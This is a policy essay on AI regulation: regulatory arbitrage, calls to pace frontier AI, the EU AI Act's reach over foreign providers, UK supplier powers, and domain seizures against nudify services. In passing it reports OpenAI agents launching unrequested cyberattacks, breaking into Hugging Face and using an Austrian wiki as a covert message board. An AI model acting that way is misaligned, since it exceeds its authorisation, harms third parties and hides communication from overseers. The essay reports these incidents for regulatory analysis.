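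Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so it needs to keep growing quickly to pay for it. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million, which Nolan suggests may be due to competitors' cheaper models. A company in this position has a strong incentive not to let a rival release a better model while its own is still being tested.

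Still, Anthropic can afford to be careful. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and it made a profit before stock-based pay and some charitable charges. Companies do sometimes put safety first. In September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ruled out selling shares to the public that year. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

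Competition can also push companies to be more careful, according to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about the responsible practice that had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

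That is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and the critic Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the trade-off is worthwhile. His *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) points out that Anthropic has to race towards more powerful AI to set this example, which encourages others to race too. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. Recruits may also praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. The mechanism seems real for practices that job candidates can see and care about, but it's hard to believe it would lead a competitor to hold back a finished model for months.

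### Whether companies move

In the two-company game, the domestic company moved abroad to escape the penalty. The best evidence that real businesses do this comes from cryptocurrency. In an initial coin offering, a new venture raises money by selling digital tokens online, often to buyers worldwide. In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published a report concluding that the tokens sold by one such venture, the DAO, were securities. This made it likely that securities law covered many other offerings too. The report suggested that the SEC would start enforcing the law, though it came with no fines and no change in the law itself.

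Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, counted coin offerings in eight world regions from 2014 to 2021. After the report, Europe had about 14 more offerings a month than expected from the trend elsewhere. The increase began soon after July 2017 and lasted. When they left out Switzerland, the UK, Malta and other European cryptocurrency centres, the estimate fell to about 6 a month.

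The figure of 14 probably overstates the shift. Coin offerings boomed everywhere after mid-2017, and 14 is the difference between a rise of about 16 a month in Europe and about 2 a month in the average other region, a group that includes Africa and Oceania. But Europe already had 43% of the world's offerings before the report, and its share afterwards was 50%. If its share had stayed at 43%, Europe would have had about 140 fewer offerings over four and a half years, or fewer than three a month. North America should also have declined relative to the other regions if issuers were leaving it in large numbers, but it didn't.

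Sharma and colleagues also find an increase when they measure growth proportionally, so some business probably did shift. They don't claim to have proved that the SEC caused it, and they warn that a project's recorded location may be only its legal address.

An AI company would find it harder to move than a coin issuer, which needs little more than a registered company and a website. AI companies need researchers, investors and large numbers of chips. Renting chips abroad wouldn't free them from their home country's law. To escape that law they would have to move the company itself, which is much more expensive. A new company can avoid most of that expense by starting in a lenient country, and many of the coin issuers probably did so as new ventures.

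Threats to leave are weak evidence that limits would drive AI companies away. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the coming AI law, but within days he said it had no plans to go. In 2025 Anthropic warned the US government that developers might have to relocate overseas, but its reason was a shortage of energy, not safety rules.

### Arbitrage as an argument against rules

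Companies and politicians often cite the possibility of arbitrage as a reason not to regulate at all. In March 2025, OpenAI told the US government that a "patchwork" of state AI laws could burden companies, weaken the country's economy and security, and undermine American leadership in AI. It warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. This argument describes the two-company game in which only the domestic company faces the penalty.

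In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) quotes OpenAI's submission as an example of what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that the sacrifice achieves very little. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a lead gained by deregulating wouldn't last. He also denies that good regulation slows companies down much. He writes that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty, and he cites a review of research on environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness.

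Abiri argues persuasively that a country gains little by giving up oversight for years in exchange for an advantage that disappears within months. The argument is less persuasive for companies, because each has more to fear from delay when leads are short-lived. A company two months ahead can lose its whole lead in a two-month safety review. The environmental research is also an imperfect guide, since a steelworks is much harder to move than a new software company.

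He is right that governments give in to this argument. American politicians use competition with China to argue for light regulation, and China has relaxed its own rules too. A draft of its 2023 rules on generative AI would have required companies to get a licence before offering a service. The final version dropped that general requirement but kept strict controls on content. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's leniency may give its AI companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Each government can then use the other's leniency to justify its own.

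Lancieri expects governments to face a trade-off between arbitrage and a market fragmented by widely differing rules. He thinks countries with similar interests may form clubs with common rules, but that the stakes are high enough to push many towards isolation instead.

### Asking for rules that bind everyone

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. The signatories wanted the option to stop or slow down in case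 they needed it later, but did not call for doing so immediately.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when companies in a given jurisdiction develop AIs above a certain level of capability. The project, which publishes AI scenarios and policy proposals, suggests it may be good to start with domestic regulation and work on international coordination afterwards. Countries would then have something to offer each other, but until they coordinated, the rules would bind only domestic companies.

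Amodei called for mandatory testing in June. In September he went further and called for AI companies to slow down. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

His plan has three steps, divided by who would have to cooperate. Anthropic could take the first alone, by giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The second, common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, requires the cooperation of the other companies in democratic countries. It also requires government help, because some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult. The third requires agreement with authoritarian governments. The evaluators would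 also help with the later steps, because a company is more likely to hold back if someone it trusts can confirm that its rivals are doing the same.

Anthropic probably lost little ground to competitors by the step it took alone. Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. In the game, this is the move from 1 each to 3 each. He also thinks that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model faces the same limit. Within hours, Altman and Elon Musk agreed with the essay, and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chair, endorsed its direction. But Berkowitz notes that nobody in China was calling for anything similar.

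At the end of November, Amodei published an outline for American legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he suggested making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and giving the government the power to block training or releases. He wants legislation because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," though he still opposes a complete pause.

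On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. OpenAI had complained about burdensome state laws only 20 months earlier. Its leaders may have changed their minds as the technology became more dangerous. But a company that simply wanted to avoid falling behind would also oppose rules its rivals can escape and support rules that bind them too.

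An American law like this would also help countries that can't enforce their own rules against American companies. But a company that supports the law might still resist an order from one of those countries, since the order might not bind its competitors.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules in its favor. He argued that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, especially if they sell a single family of models, and that the plan doesn't work at all for the many small custom models businesses use.

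The arithmetic supports him, at least for rules that apply equally to everyone. A compliance cost of €12 million would be trivial for Anthropic but would bankrupt many startups. A startup that expected only €5 million of profit from a market would leave it, and the big companies would gain its customers.

Lawmakers can deal with much of this by exempting small developers or asking less of them. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes one attempt, the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in July and varies its requirements with the size of the developer. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

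Sacks's charge also fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. It fits audits, which cost a small company proportionally more. It fits less well with a 60-to-90-day wait before using a new model to build the next, because that would mostly slow the leading companies and give others time to catch up.

A company's position on state law is another useful test of its motives, because an industry trying to weaken regulation might well accept a mild federal law to get rid of stricter state ones. In 2025 Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants a federal law to be mostly a minimum that states can exceed, and says complying with it shouldn't protect a company from being sued. It's hard to see why a company mainly interested in capture would ask for that. But a law can be necessary and still favour the companies that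 helped design it, so legislators have good reason to check the details without relying on Anthropic's advice.

In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, it would show they were after regulatory capture. Anthropic has since pushed back its schedule for releasing frontier models and delayed the start of training its next one by six weeks. These delays are costly for a company with its spending commitments, and they go further than a cynic would have predicted, but they are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no law that would make Anthropic or its competitors wait longer.

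## Laws that apply to anyone serving the market

A market-access rule is a law that applies to any company serving a country's users, wherever the company is established. A government that can't collect a fine from a foreign company may still be able to stop it from selling to residents, and a realistic threat of exclusion can persuade the company to obey the rule.

The EU adopted the most ambitious rule of this kind for AI, the AI Act, in 2024. The EU has about 450 million residents but none of the companies that build the most capable models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) calls such a jurisdiction an AI middle power, which has to govern models built by companies it "cannot license or tax". A law that applied only to European developers would miss most of the models Europeans use.

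### Whom the AI Act covers

Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the Act to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, whether the provider is based inside or outside the EU. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can do many different tasks and that developers can build into many products. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model there in the course of business, even if it supplies it for free.

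Article 2 also covers companies that supply nothing directly to the EU if people there use the output of their AI systems. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt hires a firm in Bangalore to screen job applicants. The firm runs an AI system on its own computers and emails back a ranked list. The Act applies to the firm because the bank uses the list in the EU, even though the system stays outside it. Without this provision, the bank could avoid the rules by outsourcing.

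Read literally, the provision would cover a company in Brazil whose customer forwards one AI-written report to a colleague in Lisbon. The Act's preamble refers more narrowly to output intended for use in the EU, and courts will probably want a similar limit. The provision also mentions only AI systems, such as the screening tool, not the general-purpose models they are built on.

Providers of general-purpose models generally have to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

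### Representatives in the EU and South Korea

Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, a provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers requests from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, have a similar duty under Article 22, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028.

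A representative makes it much harder for a company to claim, as 4chan did, that a regulator never properly served its notices. It also gives the regulator some documents to read without help from anyone abroad. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This rule is weaker in practice because a law firm in Dublin can confirm that a safety report exists but can't easily tell whether a team in California did the tests properly.

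The representative isn't liable for the provider's fines. Article 101, which sets the fines for general-purpose models, applies to providers and doesn't mention their representatives. In 2021 an English court similarly held that, under data protection law, a representative wasn't liable for breaches by the company it represented. Legislators could make representatives liable or require a deposit, but few firms would then represent a company they distrusted, though that might be a good result when the company is among the riskiest.

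South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, has a similar duty. It covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. A foreign company with no Korean office must appoint a domestic representative if it passes one of several thresholds:

- total annual revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million)
- annual revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (roughly $7 million)
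- an average of a million Korean users a day

The representative deals with the science ministry, for example by submitting the results of required safety measures. If the representative breaks the law while acting for the foreign company, Korea treats the company as having broken it. But the maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has said it will hold off on fines for at least the first year. The fine is too small to give a large AI company much reason to comply, but such a company probably will anyway, because a representative is cheap and it wants good relations with the ministry.

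### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models itself. Its powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They come from four articles, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out:

| Article | What the Commission can do | What it means for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | Hand over its technical files and answer questions |
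| 92 | Evaluate a model | Give the Commission or its experts access to the model |
| 93 | Require measures | Meet neglected duties, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU |
| 101 | Impose fines | Pay up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission would normally begin an investigation with documents. If these don't show whether a provider is complying, it can test the model through its programming interface or by more intrusive means, including access to source code. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risk. The Commission will usually hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requiring measures. If the provider offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding, much as Italy's competition authority did with DeepSeek.

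A provider that stalls at the first stage risks a fine. Cornelißen notes that the Commission can fine a company for refusing access to a model or for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers, even if it never proves that the model broke a rule. This helps with the problem of obtaining evidence, which was serious for the British police in the Grok cases.

The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. If Anthropic had four quarters like its third quarter of 2026, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The Commission would have a decent chance of collecting, because the EU's treaties make its fines enforceable through the courts of every member state, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have Irish subsidiaries.

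Basing fines on worldwide turnover may lead some companies to leave the EU. A company with €10 billion of turnover might make only €80 million of profit a year there. Its maximum fine would be €300 million, nearly four years of that profit. This gives it a strong reason to take the Commission seriously while it stays, but if it expects to break the rules again, it may prefer to leave. Leaving wouldn't cancel a fine for past conduct, but if the company had already moved its money out of the EU, collecting from it would be about as hard as collecting from Clearview AI.

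An order to withdraw a model from the European market works best when the provider runs the model on its own servers, because it can then stop serving European users within hours. A provider that has published the weights can only stop offering new downloads. A provider with no European business might ignore the order, so the Commission would need help from the companies that connect it to its users.

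### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026. Its approach had been very cooperative until then, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler founded a firm that acts as a representative for AI providers, so he has seen the process closely but also benefits when providers worry about it. He reports that the Office asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The Office now expects providers to have appointed a representative, prepared their documents and either signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

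Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received requests. The Commission hasn't named them or said whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. Most requests went to companies that were not already talking to the AI Office informally. Starting with those companies makes sense because the Office knew least about them, but it means the requests are weak evidence of how the Commission would treat a leading developer that resisted.

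A harder case followed within two weeks, when OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its AI agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The Commission then confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, wouldn't say when it arrived. Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks before the public confirmation. If the report was late, the breach would be unusually simple to punish, because the Commission would only have to compare the date OpenAI learned of the incident with the date it reported it.

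On 11 September, the day researchers described another attack by OpenAI's agents, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. It's unclear whether the new powers helped ENISA get that access. By early December the Commission had not announced any fines or restrictions under the new powers.

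The Commission may struggle to use these powers against several companies at once. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that received a request, though other staff can read documents. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, the British AI minister told Parliament (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*), but it has no comparable legal power to demand a model.

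Politics may limit the Commission more than staffing does. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose view Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks that enforcement against the leading developers is politically fragile and that middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI within their borders. The United States can retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Article 93 gives the Commission a clear power to withdraw an American model, but it is much less certain that European governments would accept the consequences of using it. A company deciding whether to comply will also estimate how likely they are to do so.

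### Models used only inside a company

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Obligations under the EU's AI Act depend on a company placing a model on the market, and nobody outside OpenAI could buy this one. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover such models.

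The preamble gives this argument some support. It says that a provider who builds its own model into a product has also placed the model on the market. It exempts models used in purely internal processes, but only if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect the rights of people in the EU. An internal model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot might well be essential to providing that chatbot. An agent that breaks into other people's computers can affect their rights even if it is never offered for sale.

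Other parts of the Act suggest the opposite. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which describes most of what an internal research model does. A preamble can help a court interpret a law but can't create a duty on its own. The Act also covers a company's own use of an AI system only if it uses the system in the EU, so OpenAI could face less legal risk if only its Californian staff used the model than if colleagues in Dublin used it too.

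The text seems unclear enough that a competent lawyer could argue either side, and the EU's courts would have to decide. Even if the Commission won, it would have little power over the model, because it can't withdraw a model from a market where nobody offers it. It would have to rely on information requests, fines and the company's wish to keep selling its other models in Europe. This is a serious weakness, because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing anything as powerful, and AI systems that help build their successors do that work inside the company.

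### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its government has instead added AI measures to a bill on the security of essential services, which it introduced in November 2025. The Bill covers data centres and other listed businesses that provide relevant services in the UK, even if they are established elsewhere, according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. So it is partly a market-access rule, but it applies to companies that keep hospitals, power and networks running, not to everyone who offers an AI model.

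On 12 October 2026 the UK government said it would explore using the Bill against AI risks, including loss of control, where autonomous systems evade human oversight. It tabled an amendment a week later. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to establish how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats, and consultation and secondary legislation will follow.

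Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment much more broadly. She writes that the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require developers to test their models and punish those that refused. She argues that if an energy company uses an AI model, even an open-weight one, the developer could fall within the Bill as a critical supplier.

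The government's description focuses on operators. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the aim is to protect services such as hospitals and utilities, and promises to work out the details with "the operators who would need to deliver them". UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) likewise describe a power to impose requirements on "regulated persons", a narrower group than everyone whose software a British company uses.

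These readings conflict less than they seem to. The Bill lets regulators designate a company as a critical supplier, but as introduced, only if it supplied a regulated business directly. An American developer with a contract to run a power company's AI agents could plausibly qualify. A developer would not qualify if only consumers used its chatbot, or if a British engineer had downloaded its published weights without a contract. The clause therefore probably reaches some foreign developers through their British customers, and the regulations will determine how many. Unlike the AI Act in the EU, it doesn't apply to every developer serving the market.

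The clause also can't change much until the government makes those regulations. The Bill was still before Parliament in late October. The website compliancehub.wiki (2026) predicted that it would become law in late 2026 but have little practical effect until around 2028. Even then, a regulator that fined a foreign supplier with no British assets would have the same trouble as Ofcom.

### Orders to stop using a supplier

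A separate part of the Bill avoids that trouble by regulating the customer. In August the government proposed a "vendor-related direction", which would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier, limit their use of its products or remove equipment they had already installed. The government adapted this power from the one it used to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from British 5G networks (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). The new power would cover data centres, energy, water, transport, health and digital services, and ministers could extend it to other providers of essential goods or services.

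The order doesn't depend on the supplier's cooperation. A British hospital that ignored the order would be breaking British law, and all its property is in Britain. If an AI developer refused to let anyone test its model, ministers might be able to remove it from every hospital and power station in the country without needing a foreign court's help.

Using the power would require a national security reason. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) describes it as applying "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests", so a breach of privacy law would not normally be enough. An order under this power also leaves ordinary consumers free to use the product. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that ministers were separately exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious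 national security risks. Those powers could go further.

Secrecy makes the power less useful for changing a supplier's conduct. The government would normally have to announce that it had issued an order and name the company that received it, but it wouldn't have to name the supplier or send it a copy. It could also forbid the recipient to discuss the order. There may be good security reasons for this, but a supplier that doesn't know why it lost a customer can't fix the problem, and other suppliers can't learn from its example. Ministers can make an order public, and should usually do so if they want an AI company to change its behaviour.

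### Late and withheld models

Smith's main objection to the British plan is that regulation makes companies hold back their products. She cites the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, for a study that compared model releases in the EU and UK with those in the United States. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

About 89 of every 100 releases reached the EU on time, which is better than much of the debate about European regulation would suggest. The UK has no AI Act, so British delays may show roughly what would happen in the EU without it. If they do, the Act can explain delays to only about 4 of every 100 releases. Even that may be too many, since EU and British law also differ in other ways, such as what they require of large digital platforms. But if some companies treat Britain and the EU as one region for launches, EU rules could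 be causing some of the British delays too, and the estimate could be too low.

The percentages don't measure harm very well, because a minor model that arrives a week late counts as much as a leading model that never arrives. The harm also depends on what users miss. Smith points out that someone recently used OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Defenders who wait months for such a tool may face attackers who already have it. But if a company uses the delay to find and fix a dangerous fault, the delay serves part of the regulation's purpose.

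Two older cases give a better sense of what happens. Google opened its Bard chatbot to American and British users in March 2023 but didn't offer it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had raised concerns and Google had added some privacy information and controls. In 2024 Meta went further with some open-weight Llama models that can interpret images. Their licence gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, though Europeans could still use products that others had built with the models. This stopped European businesses from building on the models but still left consumers exposed to any risks they carried.

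Data protection seems to have mattered more than the AI Act in both cases. The cases also show that a company rarely leaves a market entirely. It can withhold one feature or model and keep the rest of its European business, so the threat of losing the whole market matters less than the simple arithmetic suggests.

### Whether EU rules spread

Supporters of the AI Act often hope it will change products outside Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. A company that must meet a strict standard in a large market may find it cheapest to meet the same standard everywhere. The EU's data protection law worked partly this way. Companies had to rebuild how they stored and handled data, and many then saw no reason to maintain a weaker system for users elsewhere.

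The effect depends on the cost of keeping two versions. Suppose the EU requires a model to refuse certain requests, and training a separate European version would cost €40 million. If refusing those requests everywhere would cost the provider only €25 million in lost sales outside the EU, it will use one version worldwide. But if the EU requires a report on the model's risks, the provider can submit it to the EU alone.

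Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement over which example is more typical. One argument is that AI rules mostly change the documents around a model rather than the model itself, so companies can easily offer Europe more than they offer other markets. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, which is expensive to customise for each market. The first argument seems right about transparency rules, and the second about rules that require new training. Many rules are between these two types, because a provider can add a filter for European users only, without changing its model.

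The effects of testing spread to other countries more easily than either argument implies. If a test for the AI Office shows that a model can help someone attack a power grid, the provider knows the model has this capability wherever it is offered. The provider may still fix the fault only in Europe, but it can no longer claim ignorance elsewhere, and its own government may ask about the results.

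The Brussels effect can't work on a company, such as Clearview AI, that doesn't need the European market. A developer that sells only to its own government, or keeps its best model for internal use, has just as little reason to adopt a European standard.

EU rules can also spread if other governments copy them. To test this, Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, as they stood at the end of July 2026. They looked for rules on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of those areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

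The mapping leaves out the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. It also can't show whether the other governments were following the EU or responding to the same risks. Still, it suggests that a developer who leaves Europe to avoid testing won't face the same requirement in the other markets on the list, which makes leaving cheaper. A provider facing €70 million of compliance costs would rather give up one market worth €60 million. If three markets of that size required and accepted the same tests, it would have €180 million to lose and would probably run them.

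## Cutting off domains, payments and app stores

The ClothOff service uses AI to undress people in photographs. In October 2025 a 17-year-old in New Jersey sued its operators, saying that a classmate had used it to turn an Instagram photo of her into a fake nude. Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court* reports that her complaint names a company in the British Virgin Islands and two people in Minsk, Belarus. Her lawyers have had trouble even finding the defendants, according to TechCrunch's *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight*.

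An AI company largely beyond the reach of European regulators still needs a web address, a host, a way for customers to find it and a way to charge them. The businesses that supply these are called intermediaries, and many are in countries whose courts can give them orders. A state that can't enforce its rules against the company directly can try to cut it off from these intermediaries instead.

"Nudify" services like ClothOff, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, are the best test of this approach because enforcers have tried to cut off almost every kind of service they depend on. The law treats them differently from sites that only publish fake sexual images, which users may have made with any tool. So far, authorities have had more success against the publishers.

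### Where a service can be cut off

| Intermediary | Who can give the order | How fast it works | How the service returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registry | A court in the registry's country | Within days of a warrant | Registers a name with a registry elsewhere |
| Internet provider | A local court or regulator, if a statute allows it | Days, or months if a court must hear the case | Changes address, or users connect through another country |
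| App store | The store itself, or an authority where it does business | Often days after a complaint | Submits the app under a new name, or relies on its website |
| Search engine or advertising network | Usually the company itself | Hours or days for each link or ad | Opens new accounts and buys new ads |
| Payment company | The company itself, or a court that freezes an account | At once | Switches to cryptocurrency or go-betweens |
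| Model-sharing site | The site itself, or a court in its home country | At once for new downloads | Users upload their copies elsewhere |

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) surveyed 181 sites that let people make fake nude images and found that they depend on few suppliers. Cloudflare, an American company that speeds up websites and shields them from attack, served 104 of the sites, and Namecheap had sold domain names to 65. Either company could disrupt a large part of the trade at once by withdrawing its services.

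The operators seem prepared to lose individual domains. Researchers who examined 28 of the sites closely found at least 12 groups of domains that appeared to share an operator, so a customer who loses one address can often use another. The owners of about 80% of the 181 sites hid their names from the public register. One of the busiest sites had companies in England and Belize, and its terms of service were governed by Estonian law.

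Some hosts also sell customers protection from the police. In October 2026 the US Justice Department seized the domain of Virtualine, a hosting service that had advertised a "protection plan" for customers under investigation. According to the department's *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), Virtualine would move the customer's servers to a shell company and switch them back on. Requests to such a host achieve nothing, so investigators targeted the host's own domain.

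### Seizing a web address

In June 2026 the Justice Department seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, two addresses for one site that published fake sexual images of famous women. This was the first domain seizure under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law that makes it a federal crime to publish such images without consent. French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on the site, and 4 million views a month, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

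The US District Court's *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2026) sets out the procedure, which doesn't involve the site's servers. An investigator swore that there was probable cause to think people were using the addresses to commit the crime, and a judge in New Jersey signed the warrant on 5 June. It ordered Verisign, the Virginia company that runs the registry for all .com addresses, to block transfers of both names and point them at government servers. Within a week, visitors saw a seizure notice. The investigators didn't need to identify the owner, whose name a privacy service had kept off the public record.

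The site had held its main address since 2007. Someone registered the second address in May 2025, about two weeks after the House of Representatives passed the Act, perhaps as a precaution. If the warrant had covered only the main address, visitors could have still reached the site through the second.

Seizing a domain name doesn't delete the site's pictures, so an owner who still has the files can put them up at a new address. That is less likely with CFAKE because police also arrested a suspect. The US Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* reports that Italian police had alerted US authorities, who shared evidence with France under the Budapest Convention. French police made the arrest in Nice on 10 June and seized cryptocurrency.

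Italy needed American help because it has no power over Verisign. But in the mailing-list exchange *New DNS vulnerability*, Beecher (2026) agreed with another network engineer that a site can avoid an American order by choosing an address whose registry is in another country, though it then has to deal with that country's law. It may also lose customers who expect a .com.

In September, Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized 12 more domains from sites that published and sold fake sexual videos of about 1,200 people. His office promised to watch for the sites' return under other names (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). Bragg said his office can act "as long as that website is accessible from Manhattan" (Cole, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, 2026), and almost every website is. A prosecutor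 in Milan could make the same claim about Milan, but couldn't give Verisign an order.

CFAKE and Bragg's 12 sites all published images. The federal crime is publishing a forgery, so a nudify service can argue that it only gives a picture to a customer, who then decides whether to publish it. Prosecutors might reply that the service helps customers commit the crime. That case seems harder to make than the one against CFAKE, which invited people to upload their fakes and displayed them publicly.

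A Texas case unrelated to AI suggests that courts can use a domain as security for a debt. The owner of a pornography site ignored a lawsuit and then the resulting judgment. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas court orders porn site to pay $9M bond* reports that a judge ordered the registry to lock the site's domain until the owner posts a $9.14 million bond and adds age checks. If courts elsewhere allow this, authorities in a registry's home country will have a much better way to pursue companies that ignore fines. Ofcom would still need an American court's help to use it against 4chan's .org address.

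Private companies can also take domains from people they can't find. The pornography company Aylo sued a pirate site and traced its alleged operator to Kyrgyzstan, where nobody answered the door. According to TorrentFreak's *Court Orders Porkbun and Other Registrars to Hand Over PornXP Domains*, an American court still awarded Aylo $10 million and the site's domains. Aylo may never collect the money, but the registrars that had sold the domains could hand them over.

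### San Francisco's lawsuit

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of the most-visited nudify image generators, many of them anonymous. ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites* reports that his office identified some of the owners by contacting the companies that provided the sites' search traffic or payments.

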